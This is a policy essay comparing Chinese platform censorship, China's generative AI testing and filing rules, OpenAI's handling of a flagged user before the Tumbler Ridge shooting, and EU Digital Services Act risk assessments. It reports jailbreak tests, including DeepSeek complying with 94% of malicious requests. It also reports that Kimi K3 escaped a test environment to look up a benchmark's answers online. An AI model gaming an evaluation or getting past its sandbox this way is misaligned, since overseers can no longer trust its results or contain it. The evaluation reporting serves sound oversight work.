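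Removal is easier to enforce because platforms know who their users are. Users must register with a real identity before posting, usually through a phone number or identity card, although they can display a nickname. Platforms must keep user records for at least 60 days, and microblogs for six months. Platforms must also grade accounts by past behaviour and blacklist serious offenders so that they can't register again under another name.

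Companies give some users' names to the authorities. In the 2012 logs, orders to report a user depended much more on the user's influence, and on whether a post was spreading or stirring people up, than on the post's subject. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou that August, censors let the news circulate but had to hide posts making appeals to other cities and report their authors. The former employee said that police had harassed people based on information from Weibo.

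If regulators think a platform has done too little, they usually summon its executives and order it to correct the problem. They can also suspend a service, have its app removed from app stores or revoke its licence. From January to November 2021 they fined Weibo 44 times, for a total of 14.3 million yuan, a small sum for a company its size. Closure and prison are more frightening. In 2016 a court sentenced the chief executive of Kuaibo, a video service that hosted pornography, to three and a half years in prison. In 2018 the government shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular site for jokes and videos. Keyword filtering would not have prevented the closure. The site rarely hosted political criticism, but its users had begun to meet offline and to recognise each other by honking their car horns in code.

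### What the platforms block

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked out parts of eight platforms' block lists by running searches. The platforms included the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing, the video services Douyin and Bilibili, the online shop Jingdong, and Weibo. Because an empty results page may only mean that a phrase has no matches, the researchers wrote queries that should always find something, such as a search on Bing for pages that contain either "microsoft" or the suspect phrase. If the normal results disappeared, the phrase had triggered a rule, and the researchers narrowed the text down until they found the exact words responsible.

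They first tested the names of 18,863 well-known people from Wikipedia. At least one platform restricted results for 1,054 of them, mostly for political reasons. Weibo restricted the most names (474), while Sogou restricted 282, Baidu 219 and Bing 189. The researchers then tested 505,903 terms that other Chinese products had blocked, and found 60,774 different rules. Since this test started from terms already known to be sensitive, it probably missed many rules.

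The companies had reached very different conclusions about what the law required. Citizen Lab notes that, in earlier research, any two companies' lists overlapped little on average. Its own tests found similar variation among search engines. For many sensitive names, an engine shows results only from approved websites, mostly state-approved news sites. Of 326 websites tested with 83 such names, Bing approved 92, while Baidu's longest list of approved sites had 301 and Sogou's shortest had 13.

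The tests also found many cases of accidental blocking. Baidu had 559 rules containing the character for the president's surname, Xi, many of them aimed at specific insults and misspellings. Bing had a single rule that restricted every search containing the character, including searches for an actress called Xi Xue. Weibo restricted the violinist Henryk Wieniawski because the Chinese spelling of his name includes the characters for Winnie the Pooh, a mocking nickname for Xi. It also restricted the English word "potato" because it contains "pot". *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering* (Zhu, Bronk and Wallach, 2011) had found the same problem in pornography filters, which caught innocent phrases that shared common characters with blocked terms.

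Companies partly choose how crude their filters are. Douyin restricted slightly more names for political reasons than Weibo did, but its narrower rules caught no unrelated people in the test. Narrow rules take more work to write and update. The Cybersecurity Law fines companies for content they leave up, which gives them little legal reason to be precise, though they have a commercial reason to avoid annoying users. Bing's results suggest that foreign ownership doesn't make filtering narrower, since its restrictions on political and religious searches affected more web pages than Baidu's. The comparison is approximate because Citizen Lab estimated each rule's effect by counting matching pages on the Canadian version of Bing.

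Some of this filtering would count as safety work anywhere. Weibo blocked searches about making guns, and Bilibili blocked searches about refining an illegal amphetamine. Jingdong used the same kind of filtering to block searches that combined "Jesus" with "children". It also blocked searches for "Dog East", a joke about its own name and mascot, which shows that a company can bring a censorship system it builds for the state to bear on its own interests too.

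Delegation did work as quickly as its supporters promise. The International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin on 17 March 2023. By 2 April, Citizen Lab had found a Baidu rule that blocked searches combining the warrant, Putin and Xi.

### Why companies sometimes disobey

Platforms also lose money when they censor. Weibo's managers knew that users could move to its rival Tencent if they found it livelier. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, coded the leaked logs and found that Weibo had disobeyed 16 per cent of the government's directives, mainly because it feared censoring more strictly than Tencent. Miller also compared the orders with the posts Weibo had censored, and found that divisions among government agencies made disobedience easier. *China's New Media Dilemma* reports that platforms have hidden key indicators from the censors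 and revived banned accounts to please their audiences.

Large companies can do this because the government depends on them. According to a discussion on the Sinica Podcast, the government lacks the technical expertise and influence over users that firms such as Tencent and Sina, Weibo's parent company, have.

*Delegated Censorship* explains the gaps differently. Its researchers founded an online political magazine, ran controlled comparisons of its articles to see which ones platforms censored, and interviewed officials. They found that scrutiny varied with an article's timing, target and stage of publication, and concluded that the state accepts this variation because blocking everything would cost too much and forfeit some benefits. Both explanations can be true, but Miller's evidence shows more directly whether companies disobey, because it includes the orders themselves. But it covers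 only one company and ends in 2014, and the newer rules and penalties may have reduced the 16 per cent since then.

China's platform rules have led companies to hire censors, build filters and identify their users on a scale they would hardly have chosen themselves. But companies direct this effort at whatever the state is likely to punish, and they limit it where it might help a rival. If an AI law combined a vague duty to prevent "harmful" answers with the threat of closure, developers would have similar reasons to make their models refuse anything that sounded alarming. Those refusals would change the product, but they could leave the dangers that are hardest to detect unaddressed.

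### How AI developers police their users

Outside China, AI developers police their users mostly under their own terms of service. They scan conversations for misuse and ban accounts. They also limit who can use the riskiest capabilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features. Such limits work only if the company checks who is asking for access. When a user appears to threaten other people, the company has to decide whether to tell the police.

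OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025. Its misuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been discussing gun violence. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, five of them children aged 12 or 13, and then herself. About 25 others were injured.

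OpenAI admits much of this history. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had considered alerting the police in 2025 and contacted them after the attack. OpenAI has also said that Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban, which it did not discover until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

The plaintiffs and OpenAI dispute what the company's staff concluded in 2025. Plaintiffs quoted by Courthouse News claim that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and suggested calling the police, but that the company's leaders refused. In newer complaints described by OPB, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and that the public relations and policy team overruled them. OpenAI says the activity did not meet its threshold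 for a referral, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The quotation about the threshold comes from Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by a law firm campaigning on the case.

OpenAI had written the threshold, interpreted it and decided that the case did not meet it. SB 53 would not have changed that, because the law was not yet in force in June 2025 and a school shooting by a human falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

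Pressure for a duty to report has come largely through the courts. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on 21 September 2026, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. The province seeks damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Its attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). Without it, the government cannot judge whether the decision not to contact the police was reasonable.

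### Should developers have to report dangerous users?

*OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes a conflict in the case between the duty to warn and the duty to keep users' conversations confidential. People tell chatbots things they would not post in public, and some may stop asking for help if they think the police could read the conversation. One reply is that OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read some of them, so users have lost some privacy even if the company reports nobody. But a report to the police can lead to a home search or an arrest, whereas the company itself can only close an account.

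False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would flag about 100,000 harmless people. Only about one flagged user in a thousand would be planning an attack. According to Edelson, OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. This objection is strong against a duty to report whatever the software flags, but much weaker when trained staff have read the conversation and believe the threat is real, as the plaintiffs say happened in 2025.

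Free expression is also at stake, because novelists, historians and angry teenagers all write about violence. A law could protect most of them by requiring a report only when there is a credible threat of serious physical harm to others. The word "imminent" in OpenAI's threshold is more difficult. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so the company could argue that the threat was credible but not imminent. Without that word, the threshold would cover more cases like this one, but also many users who would never have hurt anybody. It's hard to say how many, because the public learns about a flagged user only when something terrible happens.

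Banning the account did little good because Van Rootselaar opened another. China's real-name registration and blacklists exist partly to prevent this, but they also make it easy for the police to find critics of the government. A developer could ask for identification only from people who want access to dangerous capabilities. This would preserve anonymity for everyone else, but it would not have stopped someone who only wanted to talk to an ordinary chatbot about guns.

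If a duty to report depends on what the staff conclude, the company also has a reason to keep them from reaching a conclusion. Braithwaite's remedy for overruled inspectors would help. The law could require the head of investigations to tell a regulator whenever management rejected a recommendation to call the police. If the plaintiffs' account is right, this rule would have given somebody outside OpenAI a chance to review the decision. Because the regulator would see only the disputed cases, far fewer conversations would leave the company.

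Penalties also need to apply to both missed and unnecessary warnings. A developer penalized only for missed warnings will send too many, just as banks have flagged too many payments as suspicious and Weibo went too far when it blocked potatoes. British Columbia's lawsuit could create the same imbalance if it ended in damages for a missed warning without making clear when a warning is due. The order the province wants on how OpenAI handles violent conversations may therefore matter more than the damages.

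## Testing and filing before release: China's generative AI measures

A developer in China has less choice than OpenAI had about whether to report a dangerous user. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023) require a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities to warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report to the authorities. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and were China's first binding rules on generative AI. Unlike the platform rules, they also require a company to test its model and satisfy officials with the results before offering a chatbot to the public.

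### What the Measures require

The Measures cover services that generate text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services sold through an API. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public are exempt. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model, however powerful, and use it internally or sell it only abroad without falling under the Measures. California's SB 53 at least requires large developers to describe how they review extensive internal use.

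A provider is responsible for its model's output as a "producer" of online content. This goes further than a platform's primary responsibility, which concerns what other people post. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, points out that the category fits awkwardly, because earlier rules used it for people and organisations that create and publish content themselves, whereas a chatbot writes in response to a user's prompt. The provider must sign a service agreement with registered users but can't use it to shift all of its liability to them.

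Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and generally get consent to use personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter. Providers must also label generated pictures and videos. Separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

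Services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must also complete a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures don't define the phrase, but it clearly fits a general chatbot that can discuss politics with millions of people. Regulators can also inspect any provider and make it explain its training data, annotation rules and algorithms.

### What the government softened

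The regulator's April 2023 draft was stricter. It required providers to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, not just to work on improving it. It gave them three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat illegal output, a deadline the final text omits. The draft also lacked the explicit exemption for non-public uses and banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed.

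The final text also dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but it provides for violations to be punished under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which allows far larger fines.

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from legal experts, government-affiliated research institutes and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Some of the draft was unworkable, since nobody can guarantee the truth of text collected from the whole internet. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* adds that the three-month rule would have forced companies to retrain models outside their normal development cycles and to keep maintaining old ones. The government also feared falling behind the United States. It relaxed requirements that were expensive or impractical but kept the assessment and filing of services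 that could sway public opinion, which fits Asia Society's view that controlling information was the government's top priority.

### One model's route to the public

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. If it trained its own model, it needs a full filing. If the chatbot instead calls another company's filed model through an API, the company only has to register the application with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration.

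The company first assesses itself, currently against a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration. Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry, so some of the companies being assessed helped write the standard.

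Staff compile banks of test questions, put them to the model, check samples of the training data and write a report. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued an earlier version of the requirements, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Under that version, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part each had to sign an in-house report.

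The report goes to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, where officials also ask the model their own questions. They do not always explain why a model failed. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, so staff asked other companies what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, but the process took months.

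Once the provincial office is satisfied, the national regulator completes the filing and publishes it. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its app. It should update its keyword list at least weekly and its test questions at least monthly, and must have a procedure for reassessing the model after an important upgrade.

An official can send the company's work back, as in Braithwaite's proposal and unlike in California. But the same standard applies to all companies, and officials judge whether a particular model meets it.

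### The pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

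| Check | Question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by hand | At least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
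| Model's answers, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Suppose reviewers read a model's answers to 1,000 questions and find a listed risk in 80 of them, so the model scores 92 per cent. Software then checks 1,000 answers and flags 95, for a score of 90.5 per cent. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96 per cent, but it also refuses 21 of the 300 it should answer, or 7 per cent. It passes the first three checks on its output but fails the fourth, so it doesn't meet the standard. The company has to get it to answer at least six more of the questions it should answer while still passing the other three checks.

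The limit on needless refusals gives AI developers a reason to be precise about what they block, which China's platforms lack. A chatbot that refuses every question containing a sensitive word will fail the test. It should answer some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so developers can't keep it silent on politics altogether and have to train it to give acceptable answers.

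The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's own output, before any other processing. To pass, a developer therefore has to change the model itself rather than just put a keyword filter in front of it, so this part of the process requires more than paperwork.

However, a model can score well on average and still fail every question on one risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. A random sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 might include about 25 questions on terrorism and extremism, and a model that failed only those 25 would score 97.5 per cent. A weak model can also pass by chance. One whose true score is 89 per cent would reach 90 in about one random sample in six, so a company that kept drawing new samples could soon pass the check.

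### What changed from the 2024 version

The question bank sizes and pass marks are unchanged from February 2024. The newer standard adds requirements for models that run on phones and other devices, for finding hidden backdoors, and for the records an assessor should inspect. It drops the rule that a service built on another company's model must use one that has completed filing, though the registration system still relies on filed models. Companies also no longer have to assess the supply chain of their chips. The 2024 version called for action against users who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day, but companies can now choose those numbers.

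The most significant deletion for frontier AI is an instruction in the 2024 version's general provisions for providers to be cautious about AI that might "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the risk that models could help people write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The requirements of the 2025 standard contain no equivalent. Removing the instruction probably changed little in practice, since it came with no test or pass mark. But it moved the final standard away from catastrophic risk while models were becoming more capable.

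### What the process produces

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of filings for September and October. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the number of filed services at 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 filed that year. The pace has since risen, with 497 more services filed in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month.

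These figures show that filing hasn't stopped Chinese companies from launching AI services, but they don't show how strict the process is, since officials could approve 50 services a month while turning away hundreds or almost none. The regulator's notice leaves out how many applications officials refused, how many companies withdrew and how long the rest waited.

Delays are easier to find than refusals. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, once the Measures were in force. Sun and Zeng note that eleven companies had reportedly received approval by 4 September. Early applicants may have had an easier time because officials already knew them.

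The tests take little work. For a model that handles only text, the standard's manual checks cover at least 5,600 items: 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 tests of refusal. At two minutes each, they would take one person about five weeks. Writing the questions and retraining the model add to this, but the wait is probably a greater burden on developers, because a model that spends months in review may be out of date when it is released.

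### How Chinese models behave

Chinese models refuse political questions more often than American ones. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. The comparison can't isolate the effect of filing, because Chinese models also learn from a censored internet. These rates also don't prove that the models broke the 5 per cent limit, because a Chinese regulator might want a model to refuse many of the questions.

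Dangerous requests produced nearly the opposite result. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, reported tests of DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 per cent. CAISI was assessing a rival country's products, and it ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded files, without any filters that the company adds to its own service, but the gap is too wide for these facts to explain it away. A model can learn to refuse a plainly worded question from a test bank and still answer when somebody disguises the request.

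Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a more recent case. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The British and American testers also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

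K3 was therefore weaker than its American rivals, but the comparison measures only ability. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards that the American models' public versions keep on, and the network had no active defenders. The result still matters for regulation because Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, and could not withdraw them once people had downloaded them.

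### Can the same machinery test for catastrophic risks?

The 31 risks do not include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's escape from human control. An assessor could place some weapons questions under terrorism, violence or "other content prohibited by laws", but nothing requires a company to write enough of them to affect the result. The regime therefore mainly controls content for now, though that content includes fraud-like falsehoods, privacy violations and other harms that people outside China would also want to prevent.

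China could plausibly extend its pre-release testing and filing rules by adding a category for weapons, without creating a new agency or passing a new law. It already has offices that question models before release, a duty to repeat assessments after major upgrades, and a right to inspect training data. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese standards bodies updated in September 2025, suggests which dangers officials might add. It discusses the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that humans lose control of AI. But the framework is guidance, and a company can complete a filing without meeting a pass mark for either danger.

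The opposing view is that companies learn to pass the test rather than make their models safe. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a company trains and tests on the same questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned them. The Hangzhou company that asked its peers what officials wanted was in effect trying to find out what would be on the test. Officials' own questions give some protection if companies can't predict them.

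Training a model to pass a test does less harm when the test closely resembles the misuse it is meant to prevent. A user who wants a banned slogan will probably ask for it much as an examiner would, so practice on such questions also improves the model's behaviour in use. Someone planning a cyberattack is more likely to divide the work into innocent-looking tasks and let the model use software tools for hours. A bank of questions can't show how far the model would get in such an attack. Testers need a simulated network, like the one the British and American testers used, and experts to run it.

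The pass mark would have to change too. A provider can compensate copyright owners if one answer in ten infringes, but one useful answer in ten about making a pathogen could be a disaster. Weapons questions would need a separate mark close to 100 per cent, including under jailbreaks. Even that would not be enough for open-weight models, because users can retrain them to stop refusing. Asia Society noted that the Measures gave open-source developers no specific guidance. The Measures also exempt services not offered to the domestic public, so they do not cover internal use, where a model that evades control could do damage before any filing begins.

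### Moonshot removes hacking material

Three months after K3, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and simulated practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro before training it, a step that the standard doesn't mention. It released the model on 23 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

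The removal had a limited effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, so the new model was far better at hacking than its predecessor even after the cuts. One likely reason is that Moonshot deliberately kept general coding skills, many of which are also useful for attacks. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so it would have inherited K3's existing skills.

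No Chinese AI rule in force expressly required the removal. The standard requires companies to filter "illegal and unhealthy" information out of training data, but it defines that information mainly by 29 of its 31 risks, which don't include hacking skill. About a week before the release, the government proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). The proposal would also restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, but it was still open for public comment. Moonshot must have done most of the training before the draft appeared, although it may have known about the proposal in advance.

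Other pressures could explain the decision. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Removing the material was safety work in that it changed the product, but it can't be credited to the filing regime. Moonshot could put the material back in its next model, and it has a commercial reason to consider this because DeepSeek reports that its own open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

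## Assessing one's own risks to society: the EU's Digital Services Act

China's standard lists 31 risks for a chatbot's developer to test for and sets passing scores. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to make a broader assessment of the harm their services might do to society. Each company chooses its own method, and no official sets a pass mark. The Act calls such harm "systemic risk", a term the EU's AI Act uses differently, for large-scale harm from the most capable AI models.

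The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates and polices these services, while national authorities supervise smaller ones (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). By the end of August 2026, the Commission had designated 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

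### What the Act requires

Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content, such as terrorist propaganda
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, media pluralism and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence

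The company must consider how each risk is affected by its own choices, including its recommendation algorithms, moderation, terms of service, advertising and use of data. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes risks from how a service is built as well as from how people use it, and the duty therefore covers both. The company must carry out the assessment every year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

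Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. It lists many possible measures, such as redesigning a feature, changing the recommendation algorithm or checking users' ages, but the company chooses among them.

Under Article 42, the company must publish its assessment, its measures and an outside auditor's report within three months of receiving the audit. It may cut confidential material from the public version but must give regulators the full text. Because publication follows the audit, the public sees the assessment late. X, formerly Twitter, dated its first assessment September 2023, but it did not become public until November 2024. Asking the Commission for a copy has not reliably avoided this delay. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration when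 the Commission applied a blanket presumption of secrecy to one platform's report.

### How much the company decides

In the first reports, companies understood the same list very differently. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) compared five of them. Instagram's was almost word for word the same as Facebook's, although the two services have different users and features.

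| Service | Risks it assessed | When it scored them | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 122 risks in 19 "problem areas", most matching its own content rules | Before and after its safeguards | Ratings for problem areas |
| YouTube | Drawn from 40 risks Google wrote for all its services, almost half about design | Before and after | No table of scores |
| TikTok | Close to the Act's wording | After only | A priority tier for each risk |
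| X | Close to the Act's wording | Before and after | Full scores and the criteria for them |

The risks a company chooses to assess affect what its assessment finds. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started from its own content rules, so its assessment dealt mainly with users who break them. It barely mentioned beauty filters, lost sleep or social comparison, which can harm users who follow every rule. Bernard thought this put Meta's "thumb on the scale", since a company already has measures against what it has banned.

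Companies have just as much discretion in scoring risks. A company usually multiplies or otherwise combines its estimates of how severe and how likely a harm is, first for the service without safeguards and then with them. Google admitted that the first estimate is "theoretical, imprecise, and abstract", since YouTube without moderation does not exist. Yet a higher first estimate makes the company's safeguards look more effective.

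The Act also doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. X (2024) described its measures as proportional to its capacity and took special account of free expression. Pornhub has gone further and used its assessment to justify its refusal to check ages across its site, arguing that checks would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

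### One risk on X, from score to score

X published more of its scoring than the other services whose reports Bernard read, so its *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) is the easiest to follow. One of the risks it scores is that terrorists will spread material on the platform.

X first estimated the risk without any controls by scoring the likelihood and severity of the harm. It divided severity into scope, scale and how far the damage could be remedied. It then scored its controls to arrive at the "residual" risk. The report has a separate section on the controls for terrorist content.

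That residual risk was high because extremists learn to get around moderation, according to a Politico Europe story relayed by Joe.My.God.'s *X Defends Moderation Practices To EU Regulators* (2024). The score before mitigation must have been at least as high, since controls are supposed to lower it.

There is little evidence for any difference between the two scores. X's auditor found that the company measured its controls only by counting valid user reports and false positives. Neither figure shows how many people saw terrorist material, and reports can fall because users have stopped bothering to make them. X also had a general policy of limiting the reach of some posts instead of deleting them. It reported that these posts reached fewer people, but blacked out how many fewer and how often it reversed its decisions on appeal. Readers therefore can't tell how much the controls reduced the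 risk.

X deserves some credit for candour in giving itself a high risk score under a method it had designed, but its later reports were less candid. In its 2024 report, X found that controls reduced the risk to "a low or medium level" in most areas. X (2025) reported the same result in the same words, changing only the year label from "Y2" to "Y3".

Elsewhere in the first report, X acknowledged that heavy use of social media might lead to depression, isolation and suicidal thoughts. In response, it cited its ban on posts that encourage suicide, which does not address heavy use. This example of a measure that does not match the risk comes from the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025).

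### What evaluators made of the first reports

That group, a coalition of advocacy organisations, read the reports on Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X for useful practices and gaps. It found only one adequate acknowledgement of the problem of addictive design. Google stated that YouTube's features might stimulate addiction in children, and listed break reminders and switching off autoplay for supervised accounts among its measures. But neither Google nor its auditor explained how anyone had tested whether the measures worked.

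The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* reached similar conclusions about the first round, in which nineteen services published reports. It says that most assessments neglected platform design and that the round produced no new information about risks or how well measures against them worked. Snap, for instance, spent seven pages on well-being without considering a Snapchat feature that recommended adults to minors. TikTok cited a tool for limiting screen time, but documents from American lawsuits show that its own staff expected such tools to have little impact. The institute wanted platforms to use common measures of harm, user surveys and the results of their own product experiments. The experiment results would be especially informative because platforms constantly test how design changes affect what people do.

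Both evaluations rest on public versions of the reports, so a company may have done better work than its report shows. A report can also make the work look better than it was. X's report looked strong to Bernard because it was so specific, but the audit suggested that the process behind it was badly flawed.

A score also holds only while the safeguards it relies on stay in place. X had named its block button as a protection against gender-based violence, but in 2024 it let blocked accounts read the public posts of users who had blocked them. Meta had cited its policies against the abuse of women, but in January 2025 it relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The coalition asked the Commission to investigate both decisions.

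A more quantitative approach is to check a company's figures against each other. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) did this for Instagram in *From Reports to Reality*. They compared its first four transparency reports, its entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions, its first risk assessment and the audit, looking for mismatches within a report, between sources and over time.

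Instagram's first transparency report counted 76.3 million removals of content but gave a category for only 4.9 million. Much of the remainder was probably spam, which became a separate category in the next report, and by the fourth report the unexplained share was no more than about 2 per cent. The larger problem was that the reports didn't match the database. The third report counted 18.0 million closed accounts, while the database had 12.6 million for the same period. For the fourth period, the report counted 18.5 million and the database had 23.7 million. Total removals fell by 91 per cent over the four reports, and Instagram didn't explain why.

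These mismatches don't prove that Instagram misreported anything, because the database refers to account "restrictions" and the reports to "terminations", and the two may count different things. But they leave outsiders unable to use either source to check the risk assessment. Neither source even had a category that matched election interference, so outsiders couldn't use Instagram's enforcement figures to check any claim that its measures had reduced that risk.

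### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The November 2025 reports changed little on elections. *From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, compared them with the first set on four benchmarks, including how far companies had built design risks into their assessments and how broadly they understood civic debate. It found no "substantive evolution". The business news site PYMNTS reported that minors, access for researchers and users' appeals came up repeatedly in the 2025 reports as a whole.

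Regulators did not push companies very hard at first. The Act requires the European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators sit, to publish with the Commission a yearly overview of systemic risks. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, found that the first overview mostly recapped what companies and outside groups had said. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) urged the Board to move from summarising to examining. In its second overview, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) paid particular attention to protecting minors.

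Coverage of minors also changed the most in the 2026 reports. The Commission had published guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compared their own practices with them. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 use its service and that criminals recruit minors there. It could have assessed both risks earlier, but it added them only after the Commission had said in more detail what it expected. The guidelines made the reports easier to compare and Pornhub's refusal easier to see. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not address whether children are safer.

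### Did an assessment ever change a product?

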